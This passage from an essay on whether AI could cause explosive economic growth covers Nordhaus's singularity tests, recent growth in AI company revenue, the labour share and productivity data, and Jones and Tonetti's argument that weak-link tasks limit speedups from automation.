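Even in mathematics, people have not kept up with AI. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why. They often value a proof mainly for its methods, which they can use on other problems, so they have yet to gain part of the usual benefit.

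### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Faster research might not change the economy much. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity, a future in which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labor and ordinary equipment.

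Suppose the price of information falls by half. If people respond by using three times as much, total spending on it rises by 50 percent. If they use only 50 percent more, spending falls by 25 percent. Information, the fastest-improving part of the economy, therefore takes up a growing share of the total in the first case and a shrinking share in the second.

Information's share of the economy matters because the economy's growth rate is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their size. If information grows by 20 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, the economy grows by about 2 percent when information makes up a twentieth of it, and by 10.5 percent when information makes up half.

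This reasoning suggests several signs to look for. Spending on information should take a rising share of the economy as its price falls. Capital's share of income should rise toward 100 percent as machines replace workers, and productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found most of these signs missing in data that ended before the current generation of AI. Capital's share had risen, but slowly, and productivity growth had not accelerated. He concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

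Spending on AI has since grown rapidly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers are spending far more even though competition from free models holds prices down, as Nordhaus's first test requires.

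The growth rate is rising partly because it combines companies that grow at different rates. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Neither company has sped up, but the faster-growing one makes up more of the total each year. Hanson's growth modes emerge in the same way.

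Such growth must also slow soon. If AI revenue were 0.1% of world output and grew eightfold a year, it would reach half of world output in three years. Nordhaus's test is about information's share of the whole economy, and a few years of growth from a very small base cannot show where that share will settle.

The second test gives weaker evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that workers received about 54 percent of income in American nonfarm business in late 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The rest goes to owners of capital and businesses. But most of the fall from roughly 63 percent around 2000 came before modern AI. At the average pace since 2000, the share would take about 150 years to reach zero. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation, such as less competition between companies.

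Productivity growth, the third test, still shows no clear break. Since late 2019 it has been close to its average since 1947. Together, the tests look somewhat more favorable to a growth explosion than they did when Nordhaus published, almost entirely because of spending on AI.

### Weak links

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in research applies to the whole economy too. Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this idea to AI in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

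Suppose a company takes ten years to develop a drug: three to find and design it, six to test it on patients and one to get approval. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the whole process takes 7.3 years. If AI makes that stage a hundred times as fast, the total falls to 7.03 years. The second tenfold speedup saves only about three more months.

More generally, suppose that a job consists of tasks done one after another, and AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of m. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

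1 / (1 − s + s/m)

| Speed of AI at its tasks | AI does half the work | AI does 90 percent | AI does 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The gains soon run out down each column but keep growing across each row, because AI takes over more of the remaining work. Explosive growth therefore depends less on how good AI is at its present tasks than on how quickly it takes on new ones. If AI did its tasks instantly, the share of work left to people would have to shrink by 23 percent a year for output to grow by 30 percent a year. If that share started at half, it would have to fall below 4 percent within a decade.

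Jones and Tonetti estimate how much past automation contributed to American growth and use the results to project future growth. In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Output is only about 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and about 20 percent higher in 2060.

These projections assume that automation will spread roughly as it did before. Earlier automation required a new machine for each task, whereas a general AI system can learn many kinds of office work at once. If AI takes over tasks much faster than tractors and industrial robots did, the model's dates will be too late. Weak links would still slow growth, but perhaps for years instead of decades.

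Weak links could explain why AI has made striking progress in mathematics and programming with little visible effect on productivity. A more mundane explanation is that most businesses have not yet reorganized their work around systems that are only months old. Either would keep growth modest for now. Once businesses had adopted AI widely, growth would rise sharply if slow adoption had been the main obstacle, but stay modest if essential tasks still depended on people.
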